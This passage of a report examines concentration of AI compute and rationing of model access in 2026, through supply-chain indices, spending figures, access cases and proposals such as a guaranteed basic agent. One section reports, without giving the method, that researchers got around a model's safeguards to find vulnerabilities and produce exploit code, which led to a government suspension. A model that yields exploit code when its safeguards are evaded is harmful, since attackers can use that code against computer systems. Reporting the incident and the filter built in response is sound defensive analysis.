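Starting from 20 per cent, the two companies would have about 40 per cent after two and a half years and more than 80 per cent after five. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, but the companies have the money to keep expanding for now. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute that year, three times as much as in 2025.

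The world's supply of compute may be growing more slowly than Epoch AI assumed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the two companies' compute still quadrupled every year while the world's grew 2.5-fold, their share would pass half in about two years, instead of just over three. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Spending is an imperfect guide to compute, because better chips increase the amount each dollar buys and higher rents reduce it.

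Patel expects the two companies to take 40 to 50 per cent of new compute in 2027, up from about a third in 2026, and to control most of the world's usable computing power by the end of 2028. He argues that they can outbid everyone else. A megawatt of compute costs roughly $10 million to $15 million a year, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one. Anthropic could therefore pay $30 million and still make a profit, but a company running an open-weight model could not if it earned $20 million from the same megawatt. If that company were outbid, its customers would lose a cheap supplier, even though anyone could still download the model.

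But Patel thinks rents would have to rise to between $25 million and $50 million per megawatt before two companies could take 70 per cent of new compute. Google, Meta and Amazon might also refuse to sell that much. A developer that holds back its best model for safety reasons earns less, so it can't bid as high. Epoch AI points out that once the two companies have taken most of the supply, they can grow only as fast as the industry builds. For their compute to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, from about $1 trillion in 2027.

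If the two developers take most of the compute, their customers may not get most of the benefit. Patel expects both to devote a growing share to research and training. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about equally between research and serving users. It has around a billion users, so the half that serves them amounts to roughly one H100-equivalent for every 1,150 people.

### Suppliers behind the owners

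The companies that own the chips also depend on others to make them. Akimitsu uses an index to measure concentration at each step of the supply chain. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies (or countries, for gallium) that would be just as concentrated.

| Step | Index | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
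| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production, by country | 9,800 | 1.0 |
| Machines for printing the most advanced chips | 10,000 | 1.0 |

Advanced packaging joins processors and memory into one unit, and a single company does close to 90 per cent of it. Customers can choose among several cloud companies, but a fault or a political decision at that one company could reduce the supply to all of them. Competition authorities in the United States can't do much about this because most of the production steps controlled by so few companies are abroad or under state control.

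The companies that control these steps have a different kind of power from cloud companies. A chip-packaging company can deny chips to a cloud company or a country, but it can't cut off one cloud customer's AI legal assistant. A cloud company can do that by closing the customer's account.

### How much companies spend

Most companies that pay for AI use little of it. *TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026) reports figures from Ramp on its customers' yearly AI spending per employee. The last column uses the earlier example of an agent task that costs $6 with Claude Opus 4.7.

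| Ramp customer | AI spending per employee per year | Agent tasks this would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $136 | 23 |
| 90th percentile | About $7,300 | 1,200 |
| 99th percentile | Almost $90,000 | 15,000 |

Among Ramp's customers, the company at the 99th percentile spends about 660 times as much per employee as the median one. The difference across all companies is probably larger, because Ramp's customers tend to adopt technology early.

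The companies that spend the most per employee include start-ups that build products on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, while Huang and colleagues put the typical Fortune 500 company well below $100 per employee. But a company with 100,000 employees that spends $100 on each has a budget of $10 million, more than twice the $4.5 million of a 50-person start-up that spends $90,000 on each. If the two faced each other in court, the large company could move some of its budget to the case.

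Spending within companies is unequal too. An American aerospace manufacturer limits employees to $250 a month, and some used that up in four days when the limit was new. At many companies, however, most employees spend far less than the limit. Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) reports that Uber's limit is $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool, so someone who uses two tools can spend $3,000. Employers ration use through these limits, so they decide who gets more rather than the supplier of compute.

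AI developers' own staff use far more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices customers pay, and one in ten was using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000, about 1,100 times what the median Ramp customer spends per employee. OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices, so its actual cost is lower.

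Most of this heavy use is for writing software. Huang and colleagues estimate that coding accounts for more than 70 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. A company that spends heavily on programming agents may use no more AI than its rivals when it negotiates a lease, so its total spending can greatly overstate its advantage there.

### Token use at Apple and Meta

Apple may be an example of heavy AI use in work closer to negotiation. Saleem's *Apple Is Now Penalizing Its Internal Teams That Don’t Use Enough AI* describes a daily budget of up to $300 in Claude tokens for staff in Apple's global sourcing teams. These staff deal with suppliers, some of which may have only a few dollars' worth of AI help. But the report rests on a single anecdote, and a budget doesn't show how much the staff used or whether they got better deals.

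The numbers for Meta are larger and better documented. In early 2026 an employee built a leaderboard of colleagues' token use. Munis (2026) reports in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* that the leaderboard recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. Meta has about 85,000 employees, so the average was about 700 million tokens each. The top user used 281 billion tokens, about 400 times the average.

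Estimates of the cost of Meta's tokens for the month differ threefold. At the $5 per million tokens that Munis uses, the total is $300 million, or about $3,500 per employee. The Pragmatic Engineer's *‘Tokenmaxxing’ as a weird new trend* puts it at $900 million, or about $10,600 per employee. The price depends on which models people used and how many of the tokens were input rather than output, and a customer as large as Meta probably gets a discount.

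Some of those tokens produced little useful work. Employees competed for titles such as "Token Legend", and some left agents running for hours to raise their totals. Developers told The Pragmatic Engineer that people at the top of the leaderboard produced throwaway work, and one blamed careless AI-written code for some service failures. Fortune (2026) describes similar pressure at Amazon, where employees worried that managers were watching their token counts, although the company had told them the counts wouldn't affect performance reviews.

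Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, says his best engineer spends the equivalent of a salary on tokens and is five to ten times as productive as a result. That may be true of one engineer, but the leaderboard can't be used to check it because it counted tokens rather than finished work. Huang and colleagues, who spoke to more than 50 companies, think Meta was unusual and blame its poor incentives.

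### What experts expect

Experts worry about concentrated power, though nobody has measured it well. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over the next five years (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. This removes some disagreements caused by misunderstanding the question.

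The experts placed power centralisation among the five most severe risks. On average, they gave it more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe even if governments and companies took practical steps to prevent one. They said the same of inequality and unemployment. They considered AI users and the public most vulnerable to AI risks in general, and developers and governments most responsible for dealing with them.

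These percentages are expert opinions, not measured frequencies. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or severe damage to democracy, so two experts who gave the same number may have imagined very different events. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to these definitions could move a risk above or below 10 per cent. The experts also rated power centralisation as a whole, so their answers don't show how much of the danger they attribute to control of compute.

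### What a measure of power would record

Chips and tokens give someone power only if they change what other people do. Dahl's definition of power suggests a more direct measure, how much more likely B is to do something when A tries to bring it about. Suppose 10 per cent of a cloud company's customers would drop a complaint against it anyway, and 60 per cent would drop it if the company threatened to close their accounts. The threat gives the company 50 percentage points of influence over complaints. If the customers could move to another supplier in a day, the company's influence might fall almost to zero even if its share of the chips stayed the same.

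A full measure would also have to include which decisions the company can influence, how many people it affects, how much it would lose by carrying out a threat, and how much a customer would lose by resisting. Researchers could estimate the customer's loss by asking how long customers would need to switch suppliers and what work would stop while they switched. Counting closed accounts would miss customers who give in to avoid losing theirs.

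Combining all of this into a single index would require deciding, for example, whether influence over a million people's shopping counts for more than influence over one court. If a panel of experts chose the weights, the index would partly reflect their opinions, as the Delphi study does. Separate figures for each kind of influence would be harder to summarise but easier to check.

The most useful data on power among users would link each side's spending on a dispute to the result. Researchers could then estimate the exponent r from real lawsuits and negotiations instead of games and simulations. They would have to allow for people possibly spending more on cases they already expect to win. A sudden change in a supplier's usage limits could help, because it would change some people's access to compute for reasons unrelated to the strength of their cases.

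## Cases in which someone decided who could use an AI system

In late March 2026, some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's Claude models used up a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes. Anthropic told subscribers that work during peak hours would count more against their limits. Someone who ran out after 20 minutes had to wait up to 4 hours and 40 minutes, pay by the token or use another company's model.

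### Suppliers short of compute

Anthropic also saved compute in less visible ways. Scientific American reports that it stopped some outside tools, including the agent software OpenClaw, from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. A few weeks earlier, Boris Cherny, head of the programming tool Claude Code, said that Anthropic had lowered a default setting for how the model thinks. Heim adds that Anthropic made a smaller model, Claude Sonnet, the default.

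Users may not notice that their default model is weaker, although they notice a usage limit at once. In Anthropic's market experiment, people with the weaker agent rated their deals as just as fair as other participants rated theirs. Less favorable terms at peak hours mainly hurt people who can't choose when to work. A company can have an agent prepare documents overnight, but a tenant on the phone to a landlord needs an answer immediately.

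OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, as the number of developers using its programming tool Codex each week reached four million. Scientific American connects the closure to the compute shortage, though OpenAI may have had other reasons. Sora's users permanently lost access to it, but other companies sell video generators.

In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI announced a version of its next flagship model that would run on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens a second, initially only for selected customers while the company added capacity. At that speed, an agent can write 100,000 tokens in a little over two minutes. Other customers would get the same model but wait longer for its output, which matters most in a negotiation with a deadline.

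Google, the largest owner of compute, still has to ration it. The company paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back the AI researcher Noam Shazeer, according to *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, 2026). Less than two years later, Shazeer told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and he soon left for OpenAI. The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 reports that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes steps in to move compute to projects he considers important.

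Start-ups have less choice. 华尔街见闻 reported that some cloud companies asked them for multi-year contracts, up to 30 per cent of the price in advance, and a guarantor. A three-year contract for 64 chips at $2.35 an hour each costs about $4 million, so a start-up could need $1.2 million before it could use the chips.

### Rivals that rent compute to each other

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Meta for compute and Meta declined, according to 华尔街见闻, which retells foreign press reports. In May, SpaceX, whose Grok models compete with Claude, agreed to provide Anthropic with more than 300 megawatts of capacity with 220,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic raised its usage limits for Claude Code and for developers in the same announcement. Given that timing, a shortage of compute was probably the main reason for the limits.

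SpaceX could use this position against Anthropic, its competitor. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘The Gang’s All Here’ in AI* that either side can end the contracts on 90 days' notice, much less time than Anthropic would need to build a data centre. But SpaceX also depends on Anthropic, which Parekh says is its biggest customer. He says the rent from Anthropic and Google made it possible for SpaceX to sell shares to the public in June.

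In November, Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's older chips. Renting out all the chips at SpaceX's new asking price of about $5 per chip per hour would bring in about $2.2 billion a year, so SpaceX would lose about $180 million in revenue for every month they all stood idle.

Anthropic could leave because it had other suppliers. Parekh cites a report by The Information that Anthropic had signed compute deals worth $517 billion. A start-up that rents all its chips from one supplier would be in a much weaker position under the same 90-day clause.

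### The withdrawal of Anthropic's strongest models

In June, the US government cut off customers whom Anthropic was willing and able to serve. On 9 June, the company had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners who defend computer systems.

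On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order barring foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using two of its AI models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered even the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not bar.

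The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code.

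If Anthropic is right, attackers could get elsewhere most of what the order denied them. But Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, and outsiders can't compare its assessment with the government's because the government didn't explain its concern in detail in its letter.

On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public got Fable 5 back the next day, after 19 days without it. Bove (2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

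Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocked a larger number of harmless programming requests, which then went to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The company promised government testers earlier access to new models, dedicated staff and a significant amount of compute. Anthropic had already worked with government testers for almost two years, so not all of these promises were concessions to end the ban.

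When subscribers got Fable 5 back, they could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it until 7 July, and after that they had to buy usage credits. Subscribers who couldn't afford credits therefore lost access for the second time in a month, after first losing it because of the law.

Most people probably lost little in those 19 days. All of Anthropic's other models were still available, and Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few customers had reorganised their work around it. A similar order against a model that courts and law firms had used for a year would do much more damage.

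### Models that went to selected users first

Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI released a preview of its GPT-5.6 models to only 20 partners. Two White House offices had asked it to stagger the release, according to Quartz (2026). The Information reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

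The White House denies that it decided anything. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an official says that no permission "is required or granted" and points out that an executive order of 2 June rules out mandatory licences for releasing models. Both accounts could be true if the government made a non-binding request and OpenAI chose to comply. OpenAI said publicly that it didn't want such a process to become the norm, but that cooperating was the quickest way to a wide release. It had also just seen the government force a competitor's models off the market. A company may treat a request as an order if it expects an order to follow, but nobody has shown that this was OpenAI's reason.

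The delay applied to the cheaper models as well as the strongest one. OpenAI describes Terra, the middle model of the three, as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price. A company that was spending $1,000 a day on GPT-5.5 and could have switched to Terra would have paid an extra $6,500 over the 13-day delay. Customers with small budgets had the most reason to want the cheaper model.

Developers also restrict access to models under their own safety policies. Anthropic gave its first Mythos model to a handful of organisations in April because it considered existing safeguards insufficient. Less than three months later, it released Fable 5, which had similar abilities, to the public, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). But the less restricted version remained limited to the partner programme. In September, Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only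 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

Google followed a similar policy with Gemini 4 Carbon, which it released on 28 October to selected teams that defend computer systems. It planned to add users through a programme for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and large technology platforms. KIberblick's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) lists strict conditions, including a background check, records of all use and a ban on sharing access. Google explained that it was taking part in voluntary testing by the US government and wanted to adjust its safeguards. It opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026).

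For general work, other users missed little during those 13 days. Carbon scored 59 on a broad index of ability, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and GPT-6 Astra 57 (Constantin, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*). GPT-6 Astra beat Carbon on one software engineering test. Carbon's advantage may have been larger in cybersecurity, where Google reports that it led three outside tests.

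Selected users may have a model for much longer than the public dates suggest, because measuring exclusive access from a model's announcement leaves out any earlier use. KIberblick reports that the security company Wiz used Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon's predecessor, on 19 August to find flaws in the programming language PHP. Google released Argon to the public 55 days later, on 13 October.

Early access for defenders can also protect people who never use the model. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code* that Google DeepMind used agents built on Carbon to prove security guarantees for code used by the messaging app Signal.

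### The rule on renting chips to Chinese companies

The United States has required licences since 2023 for advanced chips sold to companies headquartered in China. In May 2026, the Commerce Department issued guidance stressing that the rule covers their subsidiaries in other countries, Quartz reported. But a Chinese developer could still rent the same chips from a data centre in another country, such as Malaysia.

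A rule that took effect on 19 November also restricts remote access to advanced chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), these chips now need a licence if a data centre uses them to provide "significant" compute to companies that are headquartered in China or have an ultimate parent company there. The official reason is to prevent companies from using remote access to get around existing limits on chip exports, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

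Under the rule, a Malaysian data centre that owns the chips cannot rent them to a Chinese developer without the American government's permission, even if the data centre wants to and the developer can pay.

The rule also requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for qualifying companies based in the United States. An American cloud company can therefore install chips in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one can. This may make smuggling harder, but it could also give American companies control of more of the world's compute.

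By early December the rule had been in force for less than three weeks, too short a time to tell whether it slows Chinese developers. If it does, it could also affect people outside China who use Chinese open-weight models.

Suppose that losing rented chips made Moonshot release a major Kimi model once a year instead of every six months. Suppose also that each new model is four months behind the best closed model on the day it comes out, and that the best closed models improve steadily. Users would go from being four to ten months behind, or seven on average, to being four to sixteen months behind, or ten on average. Another developer could fill the gap with its own open-weight model, but the rule may slow other Chinese developers as well.

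Chinese companies have some alternatives. They can use Chinese chips, though Huawei makes far less computing power than Nvidia. Since January, the Bureau of Industry and Security has allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China if the buyer screens its customers and an independent US laboratory tests the chips. Small rentals may also continue, depending on how officials interpret "significant".

### What decided each case

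| Case | Who decided, and how | Who lost access | For how long | What they could use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's peak-hour limits | Anthropic, by rationing compute | Heavy subscribers | Hours at a time | Other models, or Claude paid by the token |
| Sora | OpenAI, probably to save compute | All users | Permanently | Other video generators |
| Fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, by choosing customers | Everyone else | From July, until capacity grew | The same model at normal speed |
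| Meta's refusal | Meta, by keeping its compute | Anthropic | Until it found another supplier | SpaceX's chips |
| Fable 5 | US government, by law | All users | 19 days | Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the White House's request | All but 20 partners | 13 days | GPT-5.5 |
| Mythos models | Anthropic, by safety policy | All but selected partners | Since April | Fable 5, from June |
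| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google, by safety policy | All but selected defenders | 13 days | Argon, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra |
| Chip rentals | US government, by law | Chinese companies | Since 19 November | Chinese chips, licensed H200s |

In the first four cases, whoever controlled the computing power decided how much access people had. Everyone affected except Sora's users could still use the product, but less of it or more slowly. The government, and developers applying their safety policies, shut people out completely, even when the supplier had enough chips to serve them.

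It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a developer limited access because of scarce computing power or safety concerns, since either is a reason to start with a few partners. The best clue is what changed when the developer widened access. Anthropic raised Claude's limits when it got more chips, which suggests scarcity, but it brought back Fable 5 after adding a filter and getting the government's agreement, which suggests safety. The first Mythos model is harder to classify because Anthropic was short of computing power that spring and also had a serious safety concern.

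Most users had a good substitute, so one of the four conditions needed for ownership to give power over users was not met. But they had a substitute partly because each decision applied to only one company. A customer who loses Fable 5 can switch to GPT-5.5, but an order covering every American frontier model would remove both. The customer would then depend on open-weight models that no government can recall, and the November rule may slow the development of their successors.

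### Cases that didn't make the news

These cases are not a representative sample. They became public because they involved famous companies, large sums or millions of users. A cloud company that turns away a small start-up doesn't announce it, so severe cases with few victims may be missing.

These cases probably also leave out people who switched easily, because someone who reaches Claude's limit and opens another chatbot rarely makes the news. Codex offered more use for the money than Claude Code during the spring shortage, so some programmers had an obvious alternative. Codex's count of four million weekly developers doesn't show how many came from Claude or whether they lost anything by switching.

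The 19 days without Fable 5 could provide better evidence. Anthropic and its competitors could measure how much work Fable 5's users did before, during and after the withdrawal, and count how many moved to another company and how many came back. If their output hardly fell, losing a single frontier model for a few weeks does users little harm. If it fell sharply among customers who ran long agent tasks, even a short withdrawal could decide who wins a dispute that has a deadline.

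## Trials and proposals for sharing compute more widely

Suppose all the Blackwell chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 ran one capable open-weight model, and everyone on earth got an equal share of its output. Epoch AI estimates that each person would get between 150,000 and 7 million output tokens a month, depending on how much the model had to read for each request. The table also includes the middle case and shows what each person could do with the tokens. It counts an agent task as 100,000 output tokens, as in the earlier example.

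| Tokens read per request | Output tokens per person per month | What they would buy |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 7 million | 7,000 chatbot answers of 1,000 tokens |
| 25,000 | 2 million | 20 agent tasks |
| 128,000 | 150,000 | One or two agent tasks |

This is more than most people would use for personal advice. A tenant with one dispute could ask hundreds of questions and still have an agent prepare the case. But this is much less than heavy users get at work. Meta's employees averaged about a million output tokens a day, so each would use up the middle share in two days. The $300 daily budget reported at Apple would buy slightly more than a year's share.

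Pooling would help large groups. A landlords' association that has an agent prepare 10,000 cases needs compute equal to 500 people's monthly shares. A thousand tenants who pooled their shares would have twice that amount.

### Public compute programmes

Governments have so far shared compute mainly with researchers and small companies. In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which offers time on public supercomputers along with cloud computing and AI models from private companies. According to NSF, the pilot has supported more than 800 research projects. In September 2026, NSF announced a permanent operations centre for NAIRR.

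According to *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, 2026), researchers submit a proposal of up to three pages, at least two reviewers assess it, and a committee matches successful projects to machines. Applicants get an answer within three months. Projects must involve AI, and researchers must publish the results openly. A tenant could not use the programme to fight an eviction, and the answer would probably come too late even if they could apply.

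The public machines on Dahan's list have 1,360 chips of the H100 class, plus many older ones. In 2024 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, put the pilot's total capacity at about 5,000 H100-equivalents, but almost 90 per cent of that came from one supercomputer, Summit, which was due to shut down that October. In January 2026 the private offers from Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's cloud services were "on pause".

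The new funding is small by the industry's standards. Bennet (2026) reports in *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* that the $100 million will initially support ten regional hubs. The call for the operations centre offered $35 million, according to NJIT's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX could cost up to $15 billion a year, which would equal the funding for both programmes every three or four days.

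Britain's AI Research Resource gives researchers, start-ups and other small firms free compute for AI research and development, according to the British technology ministry (DSIT, 2026). Its main machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as powerful as an H100, and has served users since August 2025 (University of Bristol, *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*). New users can get up to 10,000 chip-hours over three months (UKRI, *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*). That is enough to run four or five chips continuously and would cost about $23,500 at March's H100 rental price.

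| Compute | H100-equivalents | Multiple of Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR's newest public chips, January 2026 | 1,360 | 0.25 |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 1 |
| Colossus 1, which SpaceX rents to Anthropic | 300,000 | 55 |
| OpenAI's use, December 2025 | 1.74 million | 320 |
| Google's holdings, end of 2025 | 5 million | 920 |

The British government has committed over £1 billion to expand its public computing resource at least twentyfold by 2030. If the world's compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will grow 39-fold in four years, so the resource's share could still halve.

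The European Union also builds public supercomputers, which researchers and start-ups can use through its AI factories. In 2025 the European Commission announced plans for "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. India instead subsidises the rent that researchers and start-ups pay private suppliers for chips.

There is little evidence of how much difference these programmes make. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* counts research teams and students and describes promising projects, such as a model that identifies crop pests. It reports many teams could hardly have done their work without the programme, but it doesn't compare them with similar teams that had no access. Because reviewers score the proposals, NSF could compare projects that narrowly won compute with those that narrowly missed it.

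The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) reports how much of researchers' demand for processor time it meets. In 2024, it granted 43 per cent of the time they requested. The next year, capacity tripled, requests rose by only a tenth, and it granted 84 per cent. These figures cover ordinary processors, and demand for AI chips may grow much faster when more become available.

### A guaranteed basic agent

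None of these programmes gives ordinary people a decision tool, but Sharp and colleagues discuss a proposal called "universal basic agency" that would. It treats access to an AI agent as what the philosopher John Rawls called a primary good, something people need whatever they want to do with their lives. Everyone would be entitled to an agent good enough to be useful, and would be able to use it in practice, even if some people could afford better or more agents. Sharp and colleagues leave open how good the agent should be and whether the government should provide it or subsidise private ones.

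If Britain guaranteed each of its roughly 55 million adults one agent task a week, the cost would depend mainly on the model. At May 2026 prices, a task cost $1.20 with the open-weight Kimi K2.6 and $6 with Claude Opus 4.7, so the guarantee would cost $3.4 billion a year with Kimi and $17 billion with Claude. Even the Kimi figure is more than the £2 billion that Britain has committed to all its public compute. Many people would use less than their allowance, and token prices have fallen since May, so the real cost could be much lower.

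### Cash, services or points

A government could also give people the money and let them decide whether to buy AI help. Song compares these options using the same economic model used to work out when compute earns lasting rent.

Someone who receives $62 in cash can buy a year of weekly tasks from Kimi or spend the money on something else. Someone who receives the tasks themselves, and can't resell them, has no such choice. For the same public cost, cash therefore leaves recipients at least as well off by their own judgement. But cash can't guarantee that everyone has an agent, because some people will buy other things. If the aim is for N people to use at least g units that cost q each, the cheapest possible programme costs

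q × N × g

and providing the units directly achieves this. In Song's simulation, a guarantee raised the smallest amount anyone used from 2 units to 5, but made recipients worse off by their own judgement than equally costly cash would have.

The argument for cash assumes that one person's choice doesn't affect others, which is often false in a contest. If two equally matched opponents both get the same agent, each may still have a 50 per cent chance of winning, and both would have been better off with the money. If a landlord already has an agent and the tenant doesn't, giving the tenant one can change the result.

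Points are a third method. The government gives people points that they can spend only on a fixed public stock of compute and can't sell. A person's share is then

s = S × B / (sum of everyone's points)

where S is the stock and B is the person's own points. With equal points, two people sharing 100 chip-hours get 50 each. If one has a court case and values the hours three times as much as the other, the division that does the most good in Song's model is 75 and 25. Equal points rule this out, and the two can't trade. A market would allow the trade, but a rich person with a minor problem could outbid a poor one with an urgent problem.

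Whether points or markets do more good overall depends on who owns the scarce assets. Song's simulation compared the two methods while varying the correlation between people's purchasing power and their ownership of these assets. Markets did better only when the correlation was below about −0.36, meaning that people with more purchasing power tended fairly strongly to own less. Points did better at higher correlations, including the common case in which people with more purchasing power also tend to own more.

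Giving more points to people who report greater need would fix the problem of equal shares, but it would also reward exaggeration. NAIRR and the British programme already ration compute in much this way, using reviewers to judge need and merit. Reviewing 800 research projects is practical, but reviewing millions of personal disputes would be much harder.

### Objections to a guaranteed agent

Sharp and colleagues warn that if a government guarantees access through a single provider, that provider could become entrenched and weaken competition. A voucher that several suppliers accept or an open-weight model that any of them can run would reduce this risk. Users would also need to be able to move their records between suppliers, or the supplier that held a user's history would keep an advantage.

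Another objection is that redistributing compute could take it away from large projects that benefit society. How much they would lose depends on how many people the guarantee covers. Guaranteeing every British adult one task a week would have taken about 0.15 per cent of the Blackwell capacity that existed at the end of 2025. Guaranteeing the same to everyone on earth would have taken more than a fifth, though that share will fall as capacity grows.

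The conflict is greater for public machines. If Isambard-AI stopped all its research and only ran agents, it could complete about two tasks a month for each British adult, assuming output is proportional to computing power. But its chips are older than Blackwell chips, and if each produces only a thirtieth as many tokens as a Blackwell chip, it could complete only about two tasks a year for each adult.

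People with a basic agent may still lose to those with a premium one. Zhu and colleagues describe bargaining between agents as an inherently imbalanced game. But a guarantee can help people even if they remain the weaker side. Suppose it raises a tenant's compute from a hundredth of the landlord's to a tenth. In the Tullock contest, the tenant's chance of winning rises from 39 to 44 per cent when the exponent r is 0.1, and from 1 to 9 per cent when r is 1. The chance rises more in the second case, but the tenant still usually loses.

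Access also does not ensure that people benefit. The Kenyan entrepreneurs whose businesses were already struggling did worse with free, unlimited AI advice, so a guarantee of access might need to include training or human help.

### Matching agents of similar ability

Pattison and colleagues mention proposals to give AI agents credentials that show their ability, so that agents would deal only with others of similar ability. They expect no easy solution, and ask whether inequality between agents is any worse than the inequalities that already exist. Agents could also reduce one existing inequality, the power that online platforms have over their users.

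A matching rule would be hard to apply to a tenant and a landlord. Tenants with basic agents might have fewer flats to choose from if they could deal only with landlords who also had basic agents. The landlord could also use a basic agent to negotiate and a stronger one to plan the negotiation. The credentials could be misleading, since flagship models from different developers got very different results in Liang and Xu's negotiations, and the same model can perform differently with a larger token budget. If the rule limited everyone to weaker agents, it would also discourage developers from improving agents, a danger that Sharp and colleagues see in any cap on agents' power.

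It may be easier to change the procedure so that ability matters less. If one child cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece, the child who cuts can secure half without being a good negotiator. *Agentmandering* (2025) tests a more complicated procedure for drawing American electoral districts, in which agents for the two parties take turns choosing and fixing districts from a small set of candidate maps. When the parties were given models of different ability in seven swing states, every combination produced less unfair districts than the 2020 ones used for comparison.

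This is a simulation of a problem with clear rules and a measurable result. A court or a rental website could require both sides to follow a procedure, but a tenant usually can't make a landlord accept one.

### Agents that answer to their users

Even a strong agent is of little help to a user if it works for someone else. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) argue in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* that the large online platforms will control most agents by default, because they already have the users, the data and the money. A rental website's agent, for example, would steer a tenant towards deals that benefit the platform. After several years, it would also have so much information about the tenant that switching to another agent would mean starting again with a worse one.

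One proposal is for "agent advocates", which would serve only the user and run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. This would require public access to compute and to capable models that platforms don't own, common technical standards, and rules to stop platforms from shutting out competitors. But private hardware makes it harder to share the cost of running a large model, so many users would have to choose between a smaller model and a shared service.

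*Superplatforms are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents* (2025) argues that moving control from platforms to the companies that provide agents doesn't necessarily help users. Like a platform, an agent provider decides which offers to show first and may have commercial reasons for the order. Pattison and colleagues would answer this objection with legal duties of loyalty, like those a human agent owes a client, and with the freedom to switch.

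They also argue that anyone entitled to use a website should normally be able to send an agent instead. Platforms could still block agents that cause concrete harm, such as fraud or overloaded servers, but would have to disclose what they block and why.

In the United States, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over agents that shop on Amazon's website for users, and in March 2026 a court temporarily allowed the agents to continue. Congress has only a discussion draft on agents' access to platforms, the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner released in June.
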